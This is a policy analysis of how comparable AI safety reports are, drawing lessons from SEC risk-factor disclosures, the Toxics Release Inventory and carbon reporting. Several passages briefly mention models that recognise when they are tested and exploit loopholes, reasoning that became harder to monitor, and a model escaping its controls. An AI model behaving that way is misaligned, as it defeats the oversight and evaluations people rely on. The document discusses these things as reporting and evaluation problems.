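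The levels also change over time. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, and Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face breach.

The companies still don't use common terms under the new laws. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. OpenAI has a legal framework alongside its Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently. The same model can therefore be labeled "High" in a system card and "Tier 2" in a legal filing.

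### Could one number replace the levels?

Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed common limits on how capable AI systems may become. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, explains that they want to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better:

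$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The model processes the text as $N$ short pieces, called tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability it gave to token $i$ before processing it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories.

One likely reason is that developers cut text into pieces differently. Suppose two models each give a whole passage a probability of $e^{-100}$, so they predict it equally well. If the first cuts the passage into 50 pieces and the second cuts it into 40, their perplexities are $e^{2}$ (about 7.4) and $e^{2.5}$ (about 12.2), so the second looks much worse. Calculating perplexity per character instead of per piece would solve this problem, but both developers would also need to use the same passage, and that passage should not be in either model's training data.

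Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, which have made recent models much more capable. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Attempts at a common format

Several groups have tried to make reports comparable without choosing a single measure. The effort closest to safety reports is STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, which includes a short template. Under STREAM, developers should explain which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and a human baseline performed, and what they concluded. A developer that followed the standard would give readers most of what they need to judge a test, but it could still choose a test that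 no other developer uses.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) object that most reporting standards remain proposals, and that forms make developers repeat work they have already done for their system cards. Their software instead collects published results and combines them with information about the models and tests. They based their list of what a good report should contain on 52 papers on evaluation, and refined the system through interviews with people who run or use evaluations.

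The software records what each score measures and who reported it. For example, the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" is recorded as its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version of that test, as reported by one organisation. The software then flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, who reported the score, and differences in setup that make two scores hard to compare.

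Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers had given none of these settings and the outsiders had given 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

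The last figure is the most worrying for comparing reports, but it comes from a small minority of results, and the tests that several organisations choose to repeat may be unusual. The audit covers all kinds of benchmarks, mostly tests of ordinary ability. It also relies on what was entered in the databases, so a setting that a developer printed only on page 140 of a system card may count as missing.

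The OECD's reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process applies shared headings internationally. Since 2025, developers have been able to answer a common questionnaire on how they identify risks, test and secure their systems, and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers, and about 20 organisations took part in the first round. The questions are mostly open-ended and concern the organisation's practices, not a particular model's results. A reader comparing two companies' answers about adversarial testing can learn that both do it, but not whose model withstood it better.

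The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, on subjects that include training data, computing power and the use of their models after release. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell to about 40, from 58 the year before, but part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some indicators and added new companies. Companies also earn points for disclosing information whether or not anyone can compare it with a competitor's, so two companies can each earn the point for publishing a test result even if they ran different tests.

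### One report for several governments

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Joel Christoph (2026) argues that a common format would also save developers money. He imagines a compliance team that has to choose between a report for Brussels alone and one that other regulators can use. If every government has its own template, the team might have to prepare five packages. Christoph proposes that every Model Report include a standard summary of the model version, the evaluators' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then check the evaluation against its own standard without ordering another evaluation.

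Christoph expects companies to adopt such a format voluntarily if it costs less than maintaining separate ones. Voluntary adoption is most plausible for countries that import AI. He accepts that governments trying to build their own AI industries may prefer domestic rules, even at a higher cost. He wanted the AI Office to publish the format before enforcement began in August 2026, but it appears not to have done so.

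Such a summary would describe how a company tested its model, but not necessarily why it chose one method over another. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where developers must make judgements that science can't settle. Developers could still decide as they liked, but each would have to state what it decided at each point and on what principle.

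One of her examples is how developers score refusals. OpenAI counted them as successes in Astra's capability tests, as it had in the biology tests for GPT-5.3-Codex. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and refuses the other 30. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and 57% if the tester leaves them out. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but a competitor that counted refusals as failures could report a much lower score for an equally capable model. An entry for refusals in the taxonomy would make the difference easy to find.

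Other entries would be harder to compare. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but it released the model anyway and treated the model's alignment (its tendency to act as people intend) as the main safeguard, where a competitor might have waited. The taxonomy would let the AI Office see the two decisions side by side and ask about them, though it wouldn't show which developer was right. Martino Lena hopes it would also reveal which developers are consistent outliers.

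### Would fixing the tests freeze bad methods?

Governments could make reports much easier to compare by requiring every developer to run the same tests, but the tests they chose might soon stop working. Bengio and colleagues warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes. Good tests can also become too easy within months. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and by September Astra could get close to the maximum score with the adapter. Developers would also have a reason to train their models to do well on compulsory tests. Even Anthropic, which publishes detailed thresholds, writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed them.

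Christoph proposes standardising how developers document their results while leaving them free to choose their methods. A rule could require every score to come with the harness, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the state of the safeguards, and how cheating and refusals were treated. It would still apply if the tests changed. METR and ARC Prize already report much of this. If such a rule had been in force in September, OpenAI would have had to name the harness beside its 99.9% score.

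Even when developers document their tests well, the tests can differ. Factories can report their emissions in tonnes, but developers have no common unit for biological risk. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking developers to run a few common tests under fixed conditions alongside their own, and by replacing the common tests when they become too easy for newer models. Each common test would allow a rough ranking for a year or so. Developers could still invent better tests, and regulators could look for models that did well on a common test but badly on their developer's own.

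## What happened when companies had to disclose their risks to investors?

California's reporting duty is less than a year old, so nobody can yet tell whether a mandate will improve safety reports or make them stale. Risk disclosures in US annual reports have a much longer history. In December 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most public companies to list their most significant risks, which some had already been doing voluntarily for years. Researchers can therefore compare these disclosures before and after they became compulsory. They can also use share prices to measure how volatile a company's shares later became and whether investors reacted to its warnings.

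### A legal reward for good warnings

Even before risk disclosure was mandatory, companies had a legal reason to describe their risks. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects a company from lawsuits over a forecast that proves wrong, if the forecast came with "meaningful cautionary statements". The act doesn't define "meaningful", but *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) describes how Congress and the courts interpreted it. The congressional report on the act stated that "boilerplate warnings will not suffice". Courts refused protection when warnings were cursory, too cryptic for an ordinary investor, or unchanged even though the risks had changed.

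Companies likely to be sued had good reason to write detailed warnings and keep them up to date. Other companies had little to gain from doing so, and a frank list of weaknesses could help their competitors.

The SEC's rule required both kinds of company to include a separate section on risk factors in their annual reports, and to update it quarterly if the risks changed materially. The SEC didn't specify which risks to cover, but it told companies to write in plain English and leave out risks that could affect any business. The smallest companies were exempt.

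### The same companies before and after 2005

Nelson and Pritchard used the risk of a lawsuit to separate companies that already had a reason to disclose from those that didn't. They estimated each company's yearly chance of facing a securities fraud class action from its size, share turnover, recent falls in its share price and several other factors. Only the top 10% of companies faced a substantial risk, about 13% a year on average. They randomly picked 181 companies that had been in the top 10% at least once while disclosure was voluntary. They also picked 112 that had always been in the bottom 60%, and collected the risk factors both groups disclosed from 1996 to 2010.

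They measured how long each year's risk factors were, how hard they were to read and how closely they repeated the previous year's. For difficulty they used the Fog index, which estimates from sentence length and long words how many years of education a reader needs. For repetition they calculated the share of three-word sequences that two years' texts have in common:

$$\text{resemblance}(A,B)=\frac{|S(A)\cap S(B)|}{|S(A)\cup S(B)|}$$

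$S(A)$ and $S(B)$ are the sets of three-word sequences in the two texts. If a company writes "Our main supplier is in Taiwan" one year and "Our main supplier is in Vietnam" the next, each sentence has four sequences. They share three of the five distinct sequences, so the resemblance is 3/5, or 0.6. Cosine similarity would give the same pair a higher score, 0.83, because it counts single words.

The table shows medians for the voluntary years (1996–2004) and the mandatory years (2005–2010). The word counts are approximate.

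| | Lawsuit-prone, voluntary | Lawsuit-prone, mandatory | Rarely sued, voluntary | Rarely sued, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 2,250 | 5,380 | 240 | 2,620 |
| Resemblance to previous year | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Years of education needed | 21.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |

The mandate most clearly lengthened the risk factors of rarely sued companies, which grew about elevenfold. Their median length had never exceeded 600 words while disclosure was voluntary, and it jumped in 2005. The lawsuit-prone companies also wrote more, but their text had been growing steadily since 1996 and might have kept growing without the rule. Adjusted for size, auditor and other differences, their risk factors were about 3.7 times as long as the other companies' before the mandate and about twice as long afterwards.

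The rarely sued companies' text also became easier to read, though "easier" still meant 21 years of education.

Nelson and Pritchard conclude that the rarely sued companies also began to revise their risk factors more each year, but their data support this less well. These companies had to write a lot of new text to comply in 2005, so their resemblance scores fell sharply that year but soon returned to their earlier level. With 2005 left out, the two groups repeated themselves to a similar degree, apparently in part because the lawsuit-prone companies had started to copy more. A resemblance of 0.64 between two texts of equal length means about 78% of the three-word sequences carried over from one year to the next.

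Companies copied mostly from themselves. The average resemblance between two different companies' risk factors was only 0.02.

If AI developers behave the same way, those that published little voluntarily will write far more in their first mandatory reports and then reuse most of that text in later ones. The precedent is imperfect, though, because many companies dropped out of the sample, which averaged about 180 reports a year before the mandate and 103 afterwards, and those that remained may not be typical. The mandatory years also include the 2008 financial crisis, which gave nearly every company new risks to describe.

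### Lawsuits make the text longer

Nelson and Pritchard also found that a rise of ten percentage points in a company's risk of being sued went with about 120 extra words of risk disclosure while disclosure was voluntary and about 680 under the mandate, though the second estimate is less certain. When the risk fell, companies didn't cut the text. Keeping an old warning does a company almost no harm until the warning is obviously outdated, as one about the "Year 2000" computer problem would be in 2001.

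A higher risk of being sued had no measurable effect on how much a company revised its existing text or how readable that text was. While disclosure was voluntary, companies prone to lawsuits wrote better warnings on average, but an increase in that risk mostly led them to write longer warnings.

AI developers don't have quite the same incentive, because none of the state AI laws rewards a specific warning with protection from lawsuits.

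### Did the warnings predict anything?

Longer disclosures aren't necessarily useful, so Nelson and Pritchard compared the length of each company's risk disclosure with two measures of its shares' risk over the following year: beta, which is how strongly a share moves with the whole market, and the volatility that market movements don't explain. They adjusted for the share's previous risk and for the company's size, growth and other characteristics.

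| | Lawsuit-prone companies | Rarely sued companies |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary years | Longer text preceded higher beta and higher volatility | Longer text preceded lower volatility and had no clear link with beta |
| Mandatory years | Longer text preceded higher volatility, with no clear link to beta | Longer text preceded higher volatility, with no clear link to beta |

While disclosure was voluntary, an investor who treated a long list of risks as a warning would have been right only about lawsuit-prone companies. Under the mandate, the investor would have been right about volatility at the other companies too. This is probably the best evidence here that a reporting duty can make weak reports more informative.

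The lawsuit-prone companies' text stopped predicting beta after 2005, but the later estimate is too imprecise to show that the relationship weakened. The effects were also small. In the voluntary years, doubling the length of a lawsuit-prone company's risk factors was associated with an increase in beta of about 0.03, compared with a typical share's beta of around 1. Nelson and Pritchard also tested repetition and readability, but neither helped to predict risk, so they found no sign that stale text was less informative than fresh text.

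### Longer reports with fewer particulars

Dyer and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 US companies between 1996 and 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. To find out why, they used software that grouped words that tend to occur together into 150 topics. The software can recognise a discussion of risk anywhere in a report.

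Three topics account for nearly all the growth: risk factors, the controls companies use to prevent accounting errors, and "fair value" (estimates of what assets are worth). Each grew sharply when a new rule took effect. The table compares them with all text that wasn't mainly about complying with a disclosure or accounting rule.

| | Risk factors | Internal controls | Fair value | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
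| Words in sentences with a phrase most companies use | 29% | 87% | 36% | 23% |
| Words in sentences with a phrase from last year's report | 86% | 90% | 84% | 65% |
| Names, dates, amounts and other particulars per 1,000 words | 14 | 26 | 19 | 54 |
| Informative numbers per 1,000 words | 1.3 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 18.9 |

Risk factors repeated the previous year's report much more than other text did and were far less specific, but they didn't contain many more common phrases. They had about one specific detail per 73 words, compared with about one per 18 words in other text. The paragraph that the software picked as most representative warns that the company relies on its key staff and might struggle to replace them, which is true of almost any business. However, the selection method favours standard wording.

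The text on internal controls had the most standard wording but nearly twice as many specific details as the risk factors. This is weak support for fixed forms, because the typical paragraph, an auditor's opinion, gets many of its details from a date and the names of standard-setting bodies, which would be the same for other companies. A mandatory form for safety reports could also score well on specific details if every developer had to name the statute, the agency and the reporting period.

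The sudden growth in 2005 suggests that companies would not have written all this without the SEC's rule change. Annual reports from companies outside the United States also suggest this, because Dyer and colleagues found virtually no text on the risk-factor topic in 16,038 of them, either before or after the change.

In the same study, the fifth of US companies with the most volatile share prices had already disclosed a lot before 2005 and added relatively little. The least volatile fifth added much more, and their risk factors were more repetitive, less specific and harder to read than the most volatile companies'. A company with few unusual risks may have little specific to disclose.

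This finding and the improvement that Nelson and Pritchard found among rarely sued companies can both be true, because a rule can improve the weakest reports and still leave them more formulaic than the rest. Nelson and Pritchard compared those companies' reports with their earlier ones, which often contained only a few hundred words on risk, while Dyer and colleagues compared stable companies with volatile ones.

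For fair value disclosures, by contrast, the companies with the most intangible assets, for which the topic mattered most, increased their text more than twice as much as those with the fewest. Neither group's text was consistently more formulaic. Dyer and colleagues suggest that companies had more freedom to tailor these disclosures to what was material. The EU code's lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models might help in the same way, by sparing companies from writing pages about small risks. But the US states require large developers to summarise their risk assessments for every new frontier model, even if it differs little from the last.

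Dyer and colleagues didn't test whether investors found the longer reports less useful, and they acknowledge that repetition might help some readers. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single result in such a broad study.

### Mandatory text can also go stale slowly

An older SEC rule requires every annual report to include a section, known as the MD&A, in which managers discuss the year's results. Brown and Tucker (2011), in *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications*, scored how much companies changed this section from one year to the next. Companies whose circumstances had changed more also changed more of the text, and share prices reacted more strongly to larger changes. But over a decade the sections grew longer while companies revised them less, and the price reaction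 weakened. Analysts' earnings forecasts were not linked to the revisions.

Nelson and Pritchard's sample shows the same trend. The average similarity between consecutive years' MD&As rose from 0.32 to 0.39 among lawsuit-prone companies and from 0.34 to 0.43 among the rest. The MD&A was mandatory throughout, so the switch from voluntary to mandatory reporting can't explain the increase. Companies may reuse more of a text as it gets longer and their lawyers grow comfortable with it. If so, the first few years of mandatory safety reports could make the requirement look more successful than it will be later.

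### Two attempts at repair

In 2020 the SEC tried to make companies' risk factor sections shorter and less generic. It required companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, group them under headings, and put generic risks at the end under "General Risk Factors". Sections longer than 15 pages also needed a summary of up to two pages.

The risk factor sections grew anyway. Mondaq (2023) describes an analysis of annual reports that 439 S&P 500 companies filed between November 2020 and May 2022. The average section grew from about 12 pages to almost 13.5, and 77% of the companies wrote more than before. The average was still below 15 pages, the length above which a company must include a summary, so many companies could write more without having to add one.

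This doesn't prove that the reform failed. Companies wrote much more about climate change in those years, which probably explains some of the extra length, and the pandemic presumably added more. Readers might also find generic risks easier to skip when they come at the end, even if there are just as many. But grouping these risks under a heading gives a company no reason to delete a warning that might help it in court.

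Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, a company had to report a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, rather than of discovering it. The company couldn't delay that decision unreasonably, but it can still take a long time to decide and meet the deadline, as with updates to Model Reports under the EU code.

A report filed quickly can also contain little information. A company that didn't yet know how much damage an attack had done could say so in its first filing and add the details later. New York gives AI developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, so a developer may likewise have to report that a model escaped its controls before knowing how. Officials can still use such a report to start asking questions, as long as they don't expect it to be as specific as a system card.

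### What investors could still learn

The risk factors companies disclosed were vague and repetitive, but they weren't interchangeable, because their length and content varied with each company's actual risks. Campbell, Chen and colleagues found in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* that riskier companies listed more risk factors and devoted more of the text to the kind of risk they faced. According to Nelson and Pritchard, the same study found that longer risk factors in 2005–2008 preceded higher beta and volatility.

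Risk disclosures were more useful when they were specific. Hope and colleagues found that markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and that analysts were better at assessing those companies' risks. The researchers adjusted for many other differences, but the wording may not have caused all of the reaction, because a company with important news may both write more specifically and see its share price move. They also found that companies wrote less specifically when disclosure was likely to help competitors. AI developers have the same worry about details of their training methods, but it's a less convincing reason to omit the number of attempts in a biology test.

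The SEC has been more sceptical about risk factors than most academics. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) points out that most of the academic evidence dates from before the financial crisis. Both sides could be right if risk factors were informative at first but became less so as companies got used to writing them, as seems to have happened with the MD&A.

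### Small changes in repetitive text

Even in later years, investors could learn a lot from the parts of a report that companies changed. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) compared the wording of successive quarterly and annual filings by US companies from 1995 to 2014. They then tested a strategy of buying shares in companies that had barely changed their reports and betting against those that had changed them more. The most profitable version would have earned 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year, beyond the return that standard measures of risk would explain. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative, as were changes to passages about lawsuits or top executives.

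So the documents could be both repetitive and informative. The repetition may even have helped, because a new sentence is easier to spot when the rest of the text is unchanged. If companies had rewritten their risk factors every year to avoid boilerplate, a researcher would have had more trouble telling which changes reflected new risks.

However, investors were slow to notice the changes. If they had read every change carefully, share prices would have adjusted at once and the strategy wouldn't have made money for months afterwards. Research on quarterly updates to risk factors suggests that investors noticed part of the news when it came out. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with updates had lower returns around the filing date than companies without them. *Risk Factor Disclosures* (2023) found that their returns stayed lower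 afterwards too, so prices hadn't fully adjusted when the updates were published.

An overall similarity score doesn't show which changes matter. In *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium*, Lyle, Riedl and Siano (2021) use software to identify individual risks that a company has added or removed. Someone comparing two system cards could do the same by hand, since a dozen developers publish far fewer reports than thousands of listed companies. It would be harder to find out whether a change warned of a real problem. Cohen and colleagues could test thousands of edits against later share prices. Serious AI incidents are rare, though, and a developer's share price, if it has one, depends on much more than the safety of its latest model.

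## What happened when companies had to disclose pollution and climate risk?

Risk factors are mostly prose, so a company can write ten pages of them without giving any figures. Environmental laws more often require quantities, such as pounds of lead or tonnes of carbon dioxide. Readers can add these up, rank companies by them and sometimes check them against independent measurements.

The best-known US example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a database in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes how much of certain toxic chemicals manufacturers release each year. In December 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released 40 tonnes of toxic gas and killed an estimated 2,000 people. Shortly afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Partly in response, Congress passed a law in 1986 that requires manufacturers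 to report their releases every year. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* explains that the inventory only required companies to disclose their releases in a simple annual statement, not to cut them.

### How a plant reports

A manufacturing plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. The annual threshold is 25,000 pounds for chemicals the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for those it uses in other ways. The list has grown from about 300 chemicals to more than 600, and the EPA has extended the requirement to mines, power stations and several other kinds of site.

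For each chemical above the threshold, the plant reports how many pounds it released into the air, water and land or injected underground, and how many it sent elsewhere for recycling or disposal. Some plants can instead file a shorter form certifying that they don't need to give these details. A December 2006 rule let more plants use the shorter form, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

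Plants must report their releases in pounds, so a general statement about taking chemical safety seriously isn't enough. The common unit also lets the EPA add up releases across plants, which nobody could do with risk factors. EPA's *TRI National Analysis 2019* (2021) puts total 2019 releases at 3.40 billion pounds. Metal mines accounted for 44% of them, mostly through disposal on their own land, and chemical manufacturers for 15%.

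But the weight of a release doesn't measure its danger. A few pounds of a very toxic substance that persists in the environment can do more harm than a much larger amount of something that soon breaks down. Location matters too. Lori Snyder, then at Harvard, points out in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), a collection of workshop papers, that a pound released in rural Oklahoma may have a different effect from one released in downtown Manhattan. The EPA has since built a model that combines the releases with data on toxicity and exposure, but for years residents who wanted to know which local factory was the most dangerous could see only which one reported the most pounds.

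The EPA also took up to 18 months to release the figures, according to Cohen's *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). A system card published on launch day is much timelier, even if its results are harder to compare with a competitor's.

### The first figures and the stock market

The EPA published the first figures in 1989. The releases were legal, but some investors seem to have disliked them. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day of publication. Resources' *The Green and the Gold*, a review of the early evidence, puts the typical loss at 0.2% to 0.3% in a sample of over 400 companies.

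These stock price losses were small, but they may have influenced managers. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose stock prices fell most later reduced their emissions more than others in the same industry. If investors caused these reductions, they did so without a regulator limiting emissions.

Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, challenged the share-price evidence. Researchers usually calculate how much each company's share price moved on a given day beyond what they would expect from the overall market, then treat each company as a separate piece of evidence. But all the companies in the inventory received the news on the same day. If another event that day had also hurt heavy industry, hundreds of share prices could have fallen together and looked like independent evidence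 that disclosure had an effect. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, she found no significant losses. She didn't repeat the test for other industries, so the earlier results may still hold there.

Bui also found that the refineries had become much cleaner since 1987, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. However, their toxic air releases rose and fell with their emissions of ordinary pollutants, such as sulphur and nitrogen oxides, which governments already limited directly. Releases were lower where refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have been a by-product of conventional regulation.

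She thinks disclosure may still have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules. Refineries in states with specific targets for reducing toxic releases had lower releases for their size. Local campaigners may also have mattered. In the EPA's collection, Michael Kraft, Troy Abel and Mark Stephan compared trends at 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997. The ratio of plants that reduced their releases to plants that increased them was higher in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. Safety reports could work similarly, through a few officials and campaigners who read them closely, even if investors and customers never look at them.

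### Did releases fall as much as companies reported?

Brookings' *Is Sunshine the Best Disinfectant?* reports that releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, based on plants' reports. The decline later slowed, and EPA (2024) reported that releases were 21% lower in 2022 than in 2013. But plants report their own releases and often estimate them instead of measuring. Some early figures were plainly wrong. Bui found plants whose reported total was smaller than the sum of their releases to air, water and land.

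De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions companies reported with concentrations measured by EPA monitors. Measured concentrations did not always fall as much as reported emissions.

They also looked for implausible figures. In many large sets of data, numbers begin with 1 much more often than with 9. Under this pattern, known as Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is

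$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, about 30% of numbers start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. If the concentrations at the monitors follow this pattern, the emissions that companies report should too. Reported emissions of lead and nitric acid didn't. De Marchi and Hamilton conclude that plants were not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals. The test can't show whether the plants were lying or estimating badly. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) later used the same law and found signs that reports of lead emissions had become more accurate.

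Accurate reports can be misleading too. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 2,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its releases have fallen by 5%, but its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, so it no longer has to report the solvent. In the inventory, its releases of the solvent drop from 2,000 pounds to nothing.

*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates how much this matters in Massachusetts. A workshop paper Bennear wrote under her earlier name, Lori Snyder, is an earlier version of the study. Massachusetts makes plants report how much of a chemical they use as well as how much they release. The form includes an optional question about why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. Between 1990 and 1999, plants reported a chemical one year and not the next in 3,758 cases, and gave a reason in 1,271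 of them.

| Reason for no longer reporting | Cases | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Still used the chemical, but below the threshold | 844 | 66% |
| Did not use it that year | 96 | 8% |
| Replaced it with another chemical | 87 | 7% |
| Eliminated it without a substitute | 60 | 5% |
| Business had declined | 31 | 2% |
| Other | 153 | 12% |

So in two-thirds of these cases the plant was still using the chemical. For the plants that gave no reason, Bennear predicted one from how close their use had been to the threshold. She estimated the missing releases in three ways. For the lowest estimate, she assumed that a plant releases nothing once it stops reporting, as most users of the inventory implicitly do. For the highest, she assumed that it keeps releasing the last reported amount forever, and for the middle one, that its releases continue their earlier trend.

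She found that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might be due to thresholds. Rankings that sort plants into four groups, from cleanest to dirtiest, might be wrong up to 45% of the time. These are upper limits, and the real distortion is probably smaller because a plant that uses less of a chemical will usually release less of it too.

The AI laws' thresholds for training computation leave a similar gap. If training became more efficient, the number of models with reports could fall while the number of dangerous models rose.

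### Greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases are easier to compare than toxic chemicals, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever a company emits it. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to disclose their greenhouse-gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with similar European ones that the law didn't cover.

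Downar and colleagues estimate that the law reduced emissions by about 8%, and they found no significant change in the companies' gross margins. They used a method called difference-in-differences. If British companies' emissions had fallen by 12% and the other companies' by 4%, for example, they would have attributed the extra 8 percentage points to the law. This assumes that both groups' emissions would have followed the same trend without the law, so anything else that affected only British companies could distort the result.

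The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a 2020 working paper, Downar and colleagues had put the effect at 14% to 18%. Jouvenot and Krueger also studied the British law and estimated about 16% in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019).

Many of the emissions were already public before 2013. Power stations, steelworks and other sites in the EU's emissions trading system had to report theirs to a public register. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to find out which sites it owned and add up their emissions. The new law required the company to put its total in its annual report. If that helped to reduce emissions, how companies present information can matter even when most of it isn't new. This could be useful to AI developers who scatter their test results over a 200-page card, and to the Illinois officials who will have to decide what "machine-readable"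 means.

In the United States, thousands of industrial sites have to measure their greenhouse-gas emissions and report them to the EPA, which publishes them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that sites reduced their emissions by 7.9% after the data became public. The evidence suggests that they did so partly because they could now compare themselves with their peers and see whether their own emissions were unusually high.

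That fits what environmental managers had told Cohen about toxic chemicals two decades earlier. Many of them closely watched competitors' disclosures to see where their own company ranked. It also supports Eric Orts's view that a report can be useful even if the public ignores it. The staff who write system cards presumably read competitors' cards too, but they can't rank their company as easily as a factory manager can, because AI companies run different tests.

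### When companies describe climate risk in words

Companies also write about climate risk in general statements, which are much harder to prove false than a figure in tonnes.

In *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) trained a language model called ClimateBERT on thousands of sentences about climate risk, so that it could find similar statements in corporate reports. They applied it to those of companies that had endorsed the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an industry-led group that set out what companies should tell investors.

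Bingler and colleagues concluded that these endorsements were mostly empty talk, and that companies mainly chose to report information that wasn't material. Reporting under the task force's recommendations was voluntary, and they thought the only solution was to make it compulsory. A compulsory rule would make it harder for companies to ignore an awkward subject, but it wouldn't necessarily make them write about the subject precisely. US companies are already required to disclose risk factors, and those disclosures are often vague.

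The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to report figures, such as tonnes of emissions and numbers of workplace accidents, and to describe their policies, plans and strategy. The first companies to report under it, mostly large listed ones, published their reports in 2025. They followed detailed standards drafted by EFRAG, a body that advises the European Commission.

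Detailed standards didn't guarantee comparable reports, because each company first decides which topics are material to it. One manufacturer may publish figures on water use while a competitor leaves the subject out. Companies most often judged climate change, their own workforce and business conduct to be material, so reports are probably easier to compare on those topics. The EU code limits this problem for AI by making every company assess the same four risks.

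The EU soon decided it had asked for too much. In December 2025, its lawmakers agreed to limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. The same month, EFRAG proposed cutting mandatory data points by 61%, subject to the Commission's approval. The Commission had told EFRAG to prioritize figures over narrative text when deciding what to keep. Companies will therefore have less to write, and what remains should be easier to compare. But the reversal came within a year of the first reports, too soon to learn whether companies would have improved with practice.

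### Which parts of a safety report are like a tonne?

In her workshop paper, Snyder distinguishes two kinds of comparable measure. An ordinal measure shows which of two plants is doing better, while a cardinal measure also shows by how much. Tonnes of carbon dioxide are cardinal because a company that emits 200 tonnes contributes twice as much to climate change as one that emits 100. Pounds of mixed chemicals may not even rank two plants correctly.

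Most numbers in a safety report give a ranking at best. If one model scores 60% on a biology test and another scores 30% under the same conditions, the first probably knows more about biology, but it isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. Both models might be harmless if the test left out the hardest step in making a weapon, or both might already be good enough to help an attacker.

Some parts of a safety report are still much closer to a tonne than others:

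| Part of the report | Can readers compare it? | What developers would have to agree on |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of testing, first internal use, release and publication | Yes, with little effort | What counts as first use |
| Number of incidents | Yes, if everyone counts the same events | A definition, and a measure of how much people used the model |
| Score on a common test | Yes, under fixed conditions | The test, the tools, the number of attempts and the scoring |
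| Description of safeguards | Partly | Which attacks to try against them |
| Chance of a catastrophe | Hardly | How to estimate an event that has never happened |
| Judgement that the risk is acceptable | No | How much risk society should accept |

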